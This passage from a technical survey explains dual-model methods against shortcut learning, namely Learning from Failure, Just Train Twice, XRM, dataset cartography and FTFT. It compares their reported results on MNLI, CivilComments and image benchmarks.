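All these methods also assume that the weak model picks up the same shortcut that the main model would. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 project that used an automated research system from Redwood Research, gives some reason for doubt. It trained classifiers on passages in which two features always occurred together, such as code written in Spanish and prose in English, then separated the features to see which one the classifier had learned. In 92.4% of pairs drawn from 37 features, a single strength score per feature predicted which one the language model Qwen3-1.7B learned after fine-tuning.

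However, strength depended on the method. The scores for fine-tuning were only weakly correlated with those for probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. A probe is a very limited learner and often relies on a different feature than a fully fine-tuned model does. If the same is true of small networks, a reference model could steer the main model away from a feature it would not have relied on and miss the one it does rely on. The project did not test this with pairs of small and large models. Its author estimates an 80% chance that the overall story is correct and thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong.

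## Misclassified instances: Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

Two of the best-known dual-model methods, Learning from Failure (LfF) and Just Train Twice (JTT), give extra weight to the training instances that a reference model gets wrong. The reference model receives the full input and can have the same architecture as the main model. LfF weakens the reference model with a special loss function, and JTT stops its training early.

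### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first tested when a shortcut does harm. They coloured the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset so that each digit had its own typical colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained on these images to recognise the digit was right on 50.3% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. A network trained to recognise the colour instead reached almost 100% accuracy despite the correlation.

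The training losses showed the same asymmetry. With colour as the shortcut, the loss on bias-aligned images fell quickly to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell only later. With the digit as the shortcut, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. A network's early predictions can therefore separate the two kinds of image, but only if the shortcut is the easier feature to learn.

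LfF strengthens these early predictions by training the reference model with generalised cross-entropy (GCE). If p is the probability of the correct label, the loss is

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an instance with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%. The model therefore learns mostly from instances it already gets right, and its performance on the difficult ones falls further behind.

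In the running example, a reference model that can use only overlap learns to predict entailment with a probability of about 0.99 when q = 0.5, compared with 0.9 under ordinary cross-entropy. The loss is designed to make the model more confident in the shortcut than the data justify.

LfF trains both models at the same time. For each batch of instances, it does the following:

1. Update the reference model r with the GCE loss.
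2. Compute a weight for each instance from the cross-entropy losses of the two models: w = CE_r / (CE_r + CE_m).
3. Update the main model m with cross-entropy, multiplying each instance's loss by w.

Nam and colleagues call w the relative difficulty. It is close to 1 when the reference model's loss on an instance is much higher than the main model's, and close to 0 when it is much lower. At the start of training, both models give every class equal probability, so every weight is 0.5 and the main model's first steps are those of ERM with the loss halved.

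If the reference model gives entailment a probability of 0.99 while the main model still gives both labels equal probability, an entailed pair gets a weight of about 0.02 and a non-entailed pair one of 0.86. The pulls on overlap are then about 8 towards "entailment" and 43 against it, so the weights overcorrect, as an overconfident reference model also does in a product of experts. The feature that tracks actual entailment still gets a total pull of 51, because all 1,000 pairs push it in the same direction. The result depends on how easily the main model can learn that feature.

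LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on the coloured digits, and from 22.7% to 41.4% on object photographs in which each kind of object usually had its own type of distortion. Nearly all of the gain came from GCE. When Nam and colleagues trained the reference model with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the main model scored 49.9% and 25.2%. The cross-entropy reference model had partly learned the digits and classified about half of the bias-conflicting images correctly, whereas the GCE reference model was close to chance on them.

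Nam and colleagues tested LfF only on images. The first results on text in this comparison come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned q separately for each dataset. The best values were 0.1 on MNLI and 0.00001 on CivilComments. At 0.00001 the loss is practically ordinary cross-entropy, so LfF ran on CivilComments almost without the component that mattered most on images.

### Just Train Twice

JTT replaces the continuously changing weights with a single list of errors:

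1. Train a reference model on D with ERM for T epochs.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training instance that the reference model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each instance in E λ times and every other instance once.
4. Train a new main model on this set with ERM.

This amounts to instance weighting with wᵢ = λ for the errors and wᵢ = 1 for all other instances. In the running example, if the reference model relies on overlap, the error set is the 100 non-entailed pairs. With λ = 9, the new training set contains 900 entailed pairs and 900 copies of non-entailed pairs, so the initial pulls on overlap cancel at 450 each. With λ = 20, it contains 2,000 copies of non-entailed pairs and still only 900 entailed pairs, so a main model that can use only overlap learns the reverse of the shortcut and gives entailment a probability of 0.31.

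JTT records only whether the reference model classified each instance correctly, so a wrong label given a probability of 0.6 counts the same as one given 0.99. Calibration is therefore less important than in a product of experts. But the length of the reference model's training matters a great deal, because a model that trains too long memorises the data and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the reference model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

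For both text datasets, Liu and colleagues used BERT for the two models and chose T = 2 and λ = 6, the largest values they tried. They trained the reference model with plain stochastic gradient descent and the main model with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, so the two models differed in more than the number of epochs.

Training twice also doubles the basic compute required, and each new setting of T requires training another pair of models. Zhang and Ré (2022) point out in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* that retraining whole models in this way can take a prohibitive amount of compute for large pretrained models.

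### The comparison on MNLI and CivilComments

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, LfF and two forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises a worst-case loss instead of the average loss.

CVaR DRO needs no group labels. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction α of training instances that currently have the highest loss. If α is close to the smallest group's share of the training data, this average is an upper bound on the loss of every group, however the groups are defined.

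Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training instance, minimises the highest average loss of any group:

J = max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓᵢ

Here n_g is the number of instances in group g. In the running example, the entailed and non-entailed pairs form two groups. A model that can use only overlap minimises J by giving entailment a probability of 0.5, which makes the two groups' losses equal even though one group is nine times as large.

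The table gives accuracies in percent. Liu and colleagues tuned all five methods on the worst group of a labelled validation set.

| Method | Group labels in training | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 82.4 | 67.9 | 92.6 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | No | 82.0 | 68.0 | 92.5 | 60.5 |
| LfF | No | 80.8 | 70.2 | 92.5 | 58.8 |
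| JTT | No | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 81.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 |

JTT had the best worst-group accuracy of the methods that don't use group labels for training. On MNLI, it gained 4.7 points over ERM on the worst group and lost 3.8 on average. Group DRO was better on both measures, and JTT closed only about half of the worst-group gap between ERM and group DRO. On CivilComments, JTT gained 11.9 points on the worst group, lost 1.5 on average and nearly matched group DRO. That comparison slightly favors JTT, because group DRO can't handle the 16 overlapping groups directly, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four broader ones, defined by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions any identity.

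JTT's gains were larger on images. Worst-group accuracy rose by 14.1 points on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which models can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The CelebA result accounts for much of the paper's headline average gain of 16.2 points over the four datasets.

The text results did not replicate well. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, ran JTT's published code with three random seeds. JTT reached 68.1% on the worst group of MNLI, about the same as the 67.9% that Liu and colleagues reported for ERM. On CivilComments it reached 77.7%, far above the published 69.3%. A difference of a few points between methods therefore means little unless the same team ran both.

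### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues examined the error sets using the group labels of the training data, which JTT does not need. On MNLI, the worst group is neutral pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, which make up 1.0% of the training data. The error set contained 67.1% of this group (recall), but the group made up only 2.2% of the error set (precision).

These figures imply that the reference model misclassified about 30% of all training pairs. Repeating that many pairs six times raises the worst group's share of the training data only from 1.0% to about 1.7%. The reference model had learned the negation shortcut. Contradictions with a negation were a fifth as common in the error set as in the training data, while contradictions without one were 1.35 times as common. But most of the error set must be pairs that are difficult for other reasons, including some with wrong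 labels.

On CivilComments, recall was 96.9% and precision 7.8%. Toxic comments that mentioned an identity were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity it was, while non-toxic ones were less than a tenth as common. The reference model evidently classified almost everything as non-toxic, so its error set was nearly the same as the set of toxic comments. Repeating those comments six times mainly corrects the class imbalance.

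A developer can do that without a reference model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the labels alone matches group DRO on CivilComments. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found more generally that balancing classes or groups is competitive with more elaborate methods and trains faster.

Class imbalance also contributes on the image datasets. Only 23% of the training photographs in the Waterbirds dataset show waterbirds. The error set contained waterbirds on water at 2.4 times their usual rate, even though their background predicts the correct label. When Liu and colleagues removed these photographs from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

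They also used the true group labels to repeat exactly the bias-conflicting photographs, as if the reference model had identified them perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. In the running example, JTT needs only a perfect list of bias-conflicting instances, but in these datasets the reference model's errors also helped because they included many bias-aligned instances of the rarer class.

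The mix of groups in the error set mattered much more than which photographs it contained. When Liu and colleagues replaced every member of the Waterbirds error set with a random photograph from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%. It fell sharply when they replaced the whole set with random training photographs, which changed the mix. They did not repeat the same-group swap on text, where members of a group may differ more in what a model can learn from them.

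### Fixed and recomputed error sets

CVaR DRO also concentrates on instances with a high loss, but it gained only 0.1 points on the worst group of MNLI. One difference is that it reselects its instances at every step, while JTT keeps the same error set throughout. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the instances CVaR DRO selected fluctuated between 1% and 10%, while its share of JTT's error set stayed at 19%. On MNLI, the worst group's share of CVaR DRO's selection shrank steadily during training.

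To test whether this difference matters, Liu and colleagues modified JTT on Waterbirds so that it replaced the error set with the main model's current errors every K epochs. They tuned the other settings again for each K:

| Error set recomputed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 89.2 | 77.1 |
| Every 20 epochs | 86.3 | 72.1 |
| Every 30 epochs | 91.4 | 86.8 |
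| Every 50 epochs | 93.1 | 88.6 |
| Never | 93.3 | 86.7 |

Updating the error set frequently lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while updating it occasionally did no harm. Liu and colleagues do not explain why, but the running example suggests a reason. Once the main model classifies the 100 non-entailed pairs correctly, they drop out of a recomputed error set and lose their extra weight. The pulls on overlap then return to 450 against 50, and the main model starts to learn the shortcut again. With a fixed error set, the pairs keep their extra weight even after the main model classifies them correctly.

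LfF's weights also change at every step. They should be more stable than weights based on the main model alone, because they depend partly on a separate reference model that keeps following the shortcut. Liu and colleagues still consider the interleaved updates a source of instability.

### The need for labelled validation groups

Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose T, λ, the learning rate, the regularisation strength and the stopping point. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The same change on CelebA lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.2% to 24.4% for LfF and from 64.4% to 36.1% for CVaR DRO. All three lowered CelebA figures are below the 47.2% that ERM reached when tuned for worst-group accuracy.

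Tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and longer training, and under those conditions instance weights lose much of their effect. Idrissi and colleagues likewise conclude that group information matters much more for choosing a model than for training it.

The need for group labels is the main objection to JTT as a method for unnamed shortcuts, since nobody can label the groups without knowing the shortcut. Liu and colleagues call removing this requirement an important direction for future work. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that the requirement defeats the purpose of finding groups automatically.

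The labels can be few, but accuracy drops when there are too few. With only a twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 60 photographs, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a likely cause, which is that a model can fit a few minority instances in the validation set by chance and still rely on the shortcut. Label quality also matters. When the study used an automatic tool to label one dataset, Follicles, choosing a model by validation accuracy was hardly better than choosing at random.

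A developer who has data with group labels can also train on it. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) use such data to retrain only the final layer of an ordinary model, without a reference model. JTT's second full training run therefore needs to offer an advantage over retraining one layer, which uses the same labels and less compute.

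Recent work still requires group labels for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compares, including those designed to work without group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data without group labels, by how clearly each instance belongs to its own class. It does this with the model being trained, because groups from a separate reference model may not match what the main model later learns. But it still uses labelled validation groups to refit the final layer and choose among candidate models.

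### Choosing a model by class accuracy

A developer can measure accuracy for each class on any labelled dataset without collecting more labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested whether this can replace group labels when choosing a model. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. On six datasets, they compared several selection rules with an ideal rule that picks the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. On average, choosing by the accuracy of the worst class gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the ideal rule, while choosing by overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below.

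This makes selection much less of a problem, but it doesn't rescue LfF or JTT on text. With no group labels in training or validation, and selection by worst-class accuracy, Yang and colleagues measured these worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Method | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| LfF | 57.3 | 42.2 |
| JTT | 65.1 | 51.0 |

Both methods did worse than ERM on both datasets. The comparison of selection rules also did not include MNLI among its six datasets, and class accuracy is probably less informative there because neutral pairs with a negation are only about 3% of all neutral pairs. If a model got every one of them wrong, its accuracy on the neutral class would fall by only about two points compared with ERM. But in the running example, the bias-conflicting pairs make up an entire class, so worst-class accuracy would reveal the shortcut immediately.

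Li and colleagues use a related rule and stop training when the average difference in accuracy between pairs of classes is smallest. If all groups have similar accuracies, all classes must too, but a model can be equally accurate on every class and still fail on a small group within each.

They combine this rule with a modified version of JTT called BAM, for "bias amplification". BAM adds a trainable vector bᵢ to the reference model's scores for each training instance:

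L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ) + c bᵢ, yᵢ)

The constant c sets the strength of these vectors. An instance's own vector can fit its label without affecting any other instance. The network quickly learns the easy instances, while the vectors account for much of the fit on the hard ones. Li and colleagues then remove the vectors, collect the instances the network misclassifies and repeat them, as in JTT. They continue training the same network, which worked better in their tests on Waterbirds than starting a new main model.

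The vectors also make the length of the first stage matter less. On Waterbirds, with c = 0, lengthening that stage from 80 to 120 epochs reduced worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 68.9%. With c = 70, accuracy barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.5%.

On MNLI, BAM's worst-group accuracy was 71.2% when Li and colleagues used group accuracy to decide when to stop training and 70.8% when they used the class rule. JTT's fell from 68.1% to 66.5% with the same change. On CivilComments, both rules gave 79.3% for BAM and 77.7% for JTT. BAM thus appears to need group labels less than JTT does, although its standard deviation on MNLI is about 1.5 points.

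Two other attempts reduced the dependence on group labels without removing it. In a test on bird photographs, *Just Mix Once* (2022) chose its settings by average accuracy and did about 5% worse than a JTT model tuned on labelled groups. When tuned for average accuracy, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) did better than earlier methods but worse than it did when tuned on the worst group.

### Inferring the validation groups

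Pezeshki and colleagues go further and infer groups for the validation data as well. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), uses two reference models that check each other:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one model on each.
2. During training, let each model predict the labels of the other half. Where a prediction contradicts the current label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that rises with the model's confidence.
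3. Among the settings tried, keep the pair of models that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Go back to the original labels and mark every training and validation instance that at least one of the models gets wrong.
5. Form groups from the labels and the marks, then train the main model with group DRO and tune it on the inferred validation groups.

With two labels and a confidence of p, the probability of changing a label is 2p − 1. In the running example, a model that gives every pair a 0.9 probability of entailment has a 0.8 probability of changing the label of a held-out non-entailed pair. Each change makes the overlap rule correct for one more pair, so both models become more confident in this shortcut. GCE has a similar effect in LfF. Because each model predicts labels for instances it did not train on, memorisation is less likely to hide the bias-conflicting ones.

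Step 3 replaces the tuning that JTT needs. A changed label indicates a confident mistake on held-out data. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels correlated closely with the worst-group accuracy the main model later reached.

With XRM's groups, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% on MNLI and 72.2% on CivilComments. With human group labels it reached 73.4% and 73.8%, and ERM without any group labels reached 67.9% and 67.2%. XRM recovered most of the benefit of human labels, but average accuracy on MNLI fell from 82.1% with ERM to 75.8%.

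XRM still depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the genuine feature. Pezeshki and colleagues test this using two versions of a coloured-digit task with indistinguishable training data. In both, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. When shape is the genuine feature, XRM with group DRO reaches 71% test accuracy, compared with 37% for ERM. The assumption fails when colour is the genuine feature, and XRM then reaches 57%, compared with 85% for ERM. No procedure can tell from the training data alone which case applies, so a developer without labelled groups needs another reason to believe that the easier feature is the shortcut.

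## Ambiguous and forgotten instances: reading the course of training

JTT's error set depends on when the reference model stops training. A model may get an instance wrong after two epochs, right after three and wrong again after four. Recording the whole training run avoids having to pick one moment, and can also distinguish instances that the model learns slowly or unsteadily from those it never learns.

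### Forgetting events, confidence and variability

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define a forgetting event as a change from a correct to an incorrect prediction on a training instance. They check an instance only when it comes up in a training batch, which saves computation but can miss events. An instance that the network learns and never forgets is "unforgettable".

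In CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, 31% were unforgettable in all five training runs. The number of forgetting events per photograph had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs with different random seeds, so forgetting is not mainly a matter of chance. Removing the 30% of photographs with the fewest forgetting events hardly changed test accuracy, while removing photographs at random lowered it quickly.

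Counting events ignores how confident the model was. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, therefore use pᵢ(e), the probability that the model gives to the correct label of instance i after epoch e. Over E epochs they compute its mean, called confidence, and its standard deviation, called variability:

μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pᵢ(e)

σᵢ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pᵢ(e) − μᵢ)²]

The following three pairs, invented for illustration, come from a task with two labels, so a probability above 0.5 means a correct prediction.

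| Pair | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | μ | σ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy-to-learn |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.26 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Hard-to-learn |

Pair B has one forgetting event, between epochs 2 and 3. JTT would miss this pair with T = 2 and repeat it with T = 3. Pair C has no forgetting events because the model never learned it. Toneva and colleagues rank such instances as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

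A plot of μ against σ is called a data map. Its outline is always curved, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and so σ² can't exceed μ(1 − μ). The variability σ can be as high as 0.5 for an instance with a mean of 0.5, but only 0.20 for one with a mean of 0.96. On WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense, μ and σ each had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs.

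### Fine-tuning again on forgotten instances

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, turned forgetting into a dual-model method for text:

1. Train a small reference model on D for five epochs and check every instance after each epoch.
2. Collect the set F of instances that the model forgot at least once or never learned.
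3. Fine-tune the main model on all of D for three epochs.
4. Fine-tune it for three more epochs on F alone, with a lower learning rate.

In the running example, F might contain only the 100 non-entailed pairs, and step 4 would then teach the shortcut in reverse. Real sets are more mixed. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the number that occur in either. In MNLI as a whole, overlap averages 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the rest. Among the pairs that a bag-of-words model forgot or never learned, the averages were 0.26 and 0.30, so the correlation was reversed but weak. The link between negation and contradiction also disappeared. Contradictions in MNLI contain a negation or similar word three times as often as other pairs, but in this set they did so slightly less often.

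The main model in these experiments was BERT-base. The BiLSTM in the table is an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions.

| Data for the second round | Pairs | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | – | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| Random pairs | 63,390 | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| Forgotten by BERT-base | 17,748 | 83.0 | 68.9 |
| Forgotten by a BiLSTM | 46,740 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
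| Forgotten by a bag-of-words model | 63,390 | 83.1 | 70.5 |

The bag-of-words model has only 560,000 parameters and an MNLI accuracy of 64.0%, yet the pairs it forgot were more useful than the pairs BERT forgot. This held even when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues cut its set of forgotten pairs to the size of BERT's. The method also worked with larger main models. The accuracy of XLNet-Large, a stronger model from 2019, rose from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS.

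BERT's accuracy on PAWS, the question pairs with nearly identical words, rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, while its accuracy on QQP fell by 1.9 points. Its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.0% on FEVER-Symmetric and by a point on ordinary FEVER data.

The bag-of-words reference model did not improve results on Adversarial NLI, the stress tests or the hard split of MNLI. Replacing it with a hypothesis-only BiLSTM raised accuracy on the hard split from 76.5% to 78.0%. The bag-of-words model seems to help mainly against word overlap, so a developer worried about another shortcut may still need a reference model built for it.

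Part of the gain on HANS comes from a change in the best cut-off for the probability of entailment. BERT could already separate many entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones before the second round, but only with a very high cut-off. The second round lowered the best cut-off to about 0.5.

The first round of training on all the data is essential. BERT trained only on the pairs it had forgotten reached 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, compared with 74.7% and 50.8% when trained on a random set of the same size. Training on the pairs forgotten by the bag-of-words model gave a better score on HANS than training on a random set (55.4% against 51.8%) but a much worse one on MNLI (68.2% against 79.9%). Toneva and colleagues had found that image networks did not need the unforgettable instances, but these text models did.

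### Training only on the ambiguous third

Dataset cartography trains the main model on a subset from the start. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on a full dataset, selected the third of the instances with the highest variability, and fine-tuned a new RoBERTa-Large on that third. For comparison, they trained models on a random third and on the third with the lowest confidence.

In the running example, suppose the reference model learns the 100 non-entailed pairs slowly, so that they all have high variability. The selected third then contains these 100 pairs and 233 entailed ones, which raises the share of bias-conflicting pairs from 10% to 30%. A main model that can use only overlap would predict entailment with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, so the selection weakens the shortcut but does not remove it.

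The table gives ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy, in percent. QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. The OOD test for WinoGrande is the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an older set of similar questions. NLI Diagnostics is a handwritten set covering many linguistic phenomena.

| Training data | OOD test | All data | Random third | Hard-to-learn third | Ambiguous third |
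|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | WSC | 79.7 / 86.0 | 73.3 / 85.6 | 77.9 / 87.2 | 78.7 / 87.6 |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 92.0 / 61.8 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 92.2 / 63.5 |
| MNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 90.2 / 65.0 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 90.1 / 66.9 |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 93.7 / 81.7 | 92.7 / 78.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third of the data beat training on all of it by 1.6 to 2.2 points on every out-of-distribution test, and clearly lowered in-distribution accuracy only on WinoGrande. Some of these gains reflect only a few answers. On WSC's 424 questions, 1.6 points is about seven answers. NLI Diagnostics has 1,105 pairs, and the SNLI and MNLI figures are the best of three runs instead of averages. The QNLI result is the most reliable, with over 5,000 test items and standard deviations of at most 0.6 points. None of these tests isolates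 a single shortcut as HANS does.

Selecting WinoGrande instances by their number of forgetting events worked poorly. Training on the third with the most events gave 84.8% on WSC, compared with 85.6% for a random third.

A small set of ambiguous instances is also not enough by itself. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-Large trained well on the most ambiguous 25% of instances, but its accuracy stayed at chance on the most ambiguous 17%, even after several restarts. It trained successfully on a random 17%. When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy-to-learn instances, training succeeded. In-distribution accuracy was then higher than with the random set, but out-of-distribution accuracy was no better.

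Sar-Shalom and Schwartz (2023), in *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics*, tried the same method with DeBERTa-Large, a newer model, on six datasets. Compared with training on all the data, OOD accuracy rose in six of eight tests, by up to 2.8 points, stayed the same in one and fell by 3.4 points in the other. ID accuracy fell on five of the six datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 87.0% to 63.8%.

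Their own version keeps the whole dataset and includes the most variable quarter three times. They also changed how variability is measured, because once a model has trained on an instance, its later predictions lean towards the label it has seen. They trained five fresh copies of the model for one epoch each, with the data in different orders, and took the standard deviation across the copies. Accuracy improved in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 0.35 points on ID tests and 0.95 points on OOD tests. This is safer than dropping two thirds of the data, but the gains are small for a method that roughly doubles the computation.

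### FTFT: cheaper reference models and early stopping

Du and colleagues designed FTFT, short for "fine-tuning by transferring training dynamics", to reduce that cost:

1. Fine-tune a small, cheap reference model on all of D.
2. Compute the variability of every instance and keep the top third.
3. Fine-tune the large main model on that third, and stop when two checks in a row show no improvement.

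The early stop relies on how quickly the main model learns from the selected third. After few training steps, it was more accurate than an ERM model, even on ID data, where the ERM model was eventually more accurate. Longer training on the selected third sometimes lowered the main model's accuracy.

The main model in the table is DeBERTaV3-Large, trained on MNLI and tested on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. "Cost" is Du and colleagues' estimate of the computation used, as a percentage of that for ERM. The other figures are accuracies in percent.

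| Reference model | Its own MNLI accuracy | Cost | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 100 | 91.2 | 59.9 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| None (ERM), stopped early | – | 67 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 44.4 | 40.3 |
| DeBERTaV3-Large | 91.2 | 200 | 90.9 | 59.0 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.9 | 217 | 90.3 | 61.0 | 46.9 | 42.7 |
| BERT-Large | 86.3 | 213 | 89.4 | 62.0 | 48.6 | 44.7 |
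| ELECTRA-Base | 88.5 | 136 | 90.3 | 60.8 | 47.3 | 42.9 |
| DeBERTaV3-Small | 87.8 | 114 | 90.8 | 60.1 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 82.1 | 105 | 90.8 | 50.7 | 39.9 | 37.1 |
| TinyBERT | 67.3 | 101 | 89.3 | 42.5 | 34.4 | 33.6 |
| ELECTRA-Base, stopped early | 88.5 | 80 | 90.0 | 60.8 | 47.4 | 44.2 |
| DeBERTaV3-Base, stopped early | 90.0 | 74 | 90.5 | 59.8 | 45.9 | 42.4 |
| DeBERTaV3-Small, stopped early | 87.8 | 52 | 90.7 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 42.4 |

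When DeBERTaV3-Large is its own reference model, as in the original form of cartography, the average over the three rounds is the same as for ERM, so cartography doubles the compute here for no gain. BERT-Large as the reference model gives the largest improvement, 2.1 to 3.5 points, but takes even more compute and lowers MNLI accuracy by 1.8 points.

The run that halves training compute uses DeBERTaV3-Small. It is not clearly more robust than ERM, since its accuracy differs from ERM's by less than a point in every round, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.6 points. ELECTRA-Base with early stopping comes closest to both reducing compute and improving robustness, with gains of 0.9 to 2.3 points at 80% of ERM's compute.

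The compute estimates are somewhat too low. They account only for model size, but the smaller reference models were trained for five epochs and the ERM baseline for four. Correcting for this raises 52% to about 56% and 80% to about 89%.

The early stopping rule also needs OOD data, because Du and colleagues checked for improvement on the OOD benchmarks' development sets. They chose the length of ERM training in a similar way, and ERM got worse on all three rounds with the same stopping rule, so the comparison is fair. They also tuned the other settings for ERM. But a developer with only ID data could not apply the rule, and without early stopping every version takes more compute than ERM.

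Results on hate speech were better for accuracy but worse for training compute. The training data were Reddit posts, and the OOD test was DynaHate, a set of posts that people wrote or altered to fool a classifier. Averaged over DynaHate's six parts, F1 was 73.8 with ERM. With early stopping, it was 75.0 with DeBERTaV3-Small as the reference model and 76.4 with ELECTRA-Base, at an estimated 78% and 108% of ERM's compute, respectively. ERM needed relatively few steps on this small dataset, so there was less compute to save.

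It is unclear why BERT-Large and ELECTRA-Base make better reference models than DeBERTaV3-Large itself. Du and colleagues suggest that less capable models memorise less and so respond more to difficult instances, but that doesn't explain why DeBERTaV3-Small, which is also less capable, helps so little on NLI. BERT-Large's advantage isn't simply a match with the test either, since the gain was smallest on the first round of Adversarial NLI, which targeted a BERT model.

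### Why very weak reference models fail

TinyBERT and ELECTRA-Small seriously hurt the main model's performance when used as reference models. With TinyBERT, the main model's first-round accuracy fell from 59.9% to 42.5%. Both also failed when ELECTRA-Large was the main model, so the problem lies with the reference models, not with how well they match the main model.

Variability is high when a model's probability changes a lot during training, and which instances change depends on how capable the model is. A capable model gets the easy pairs right almost from the start and spends the remaining epochs learning the difficult ones. A very weak model spends the whole run learning the easy pairs and never gets to the rest. For pairs A and B above, a weak model's probabilities might be:

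| Pair | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Pair A now has the higher variability, so it enters the training set and pair B drops out. If the same happened throughout the running example, the selected third would contain only entailed pairs, and the main model would train on no counterexamples to the overlap rule.

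Du and colleagues found this pattern in MNLI. They separated the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence from the rest and tracked the median probability of the correct label in each group. With DeBERTaV3-Base and ELECTRA-Base, the median for the difficult pairs rose gradually, while the median for the other pairs was high after the first epoch. With TinyBERT and ELECTRA-Small, the median for the difficult pairs stayed near zero, while the median for the other pairs rose gradually.

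The failure is hard to detect from ID accuracy. With ELECTRA-Small as the reference model, the main model reached 90.8% on MNLI, only 0.1 points below the best result for any selected subset, because easy pairs are enough to do well on MNLI. When a product of experts has too strong a reference model, the failure is easier to detect because ID accuracy collapses.

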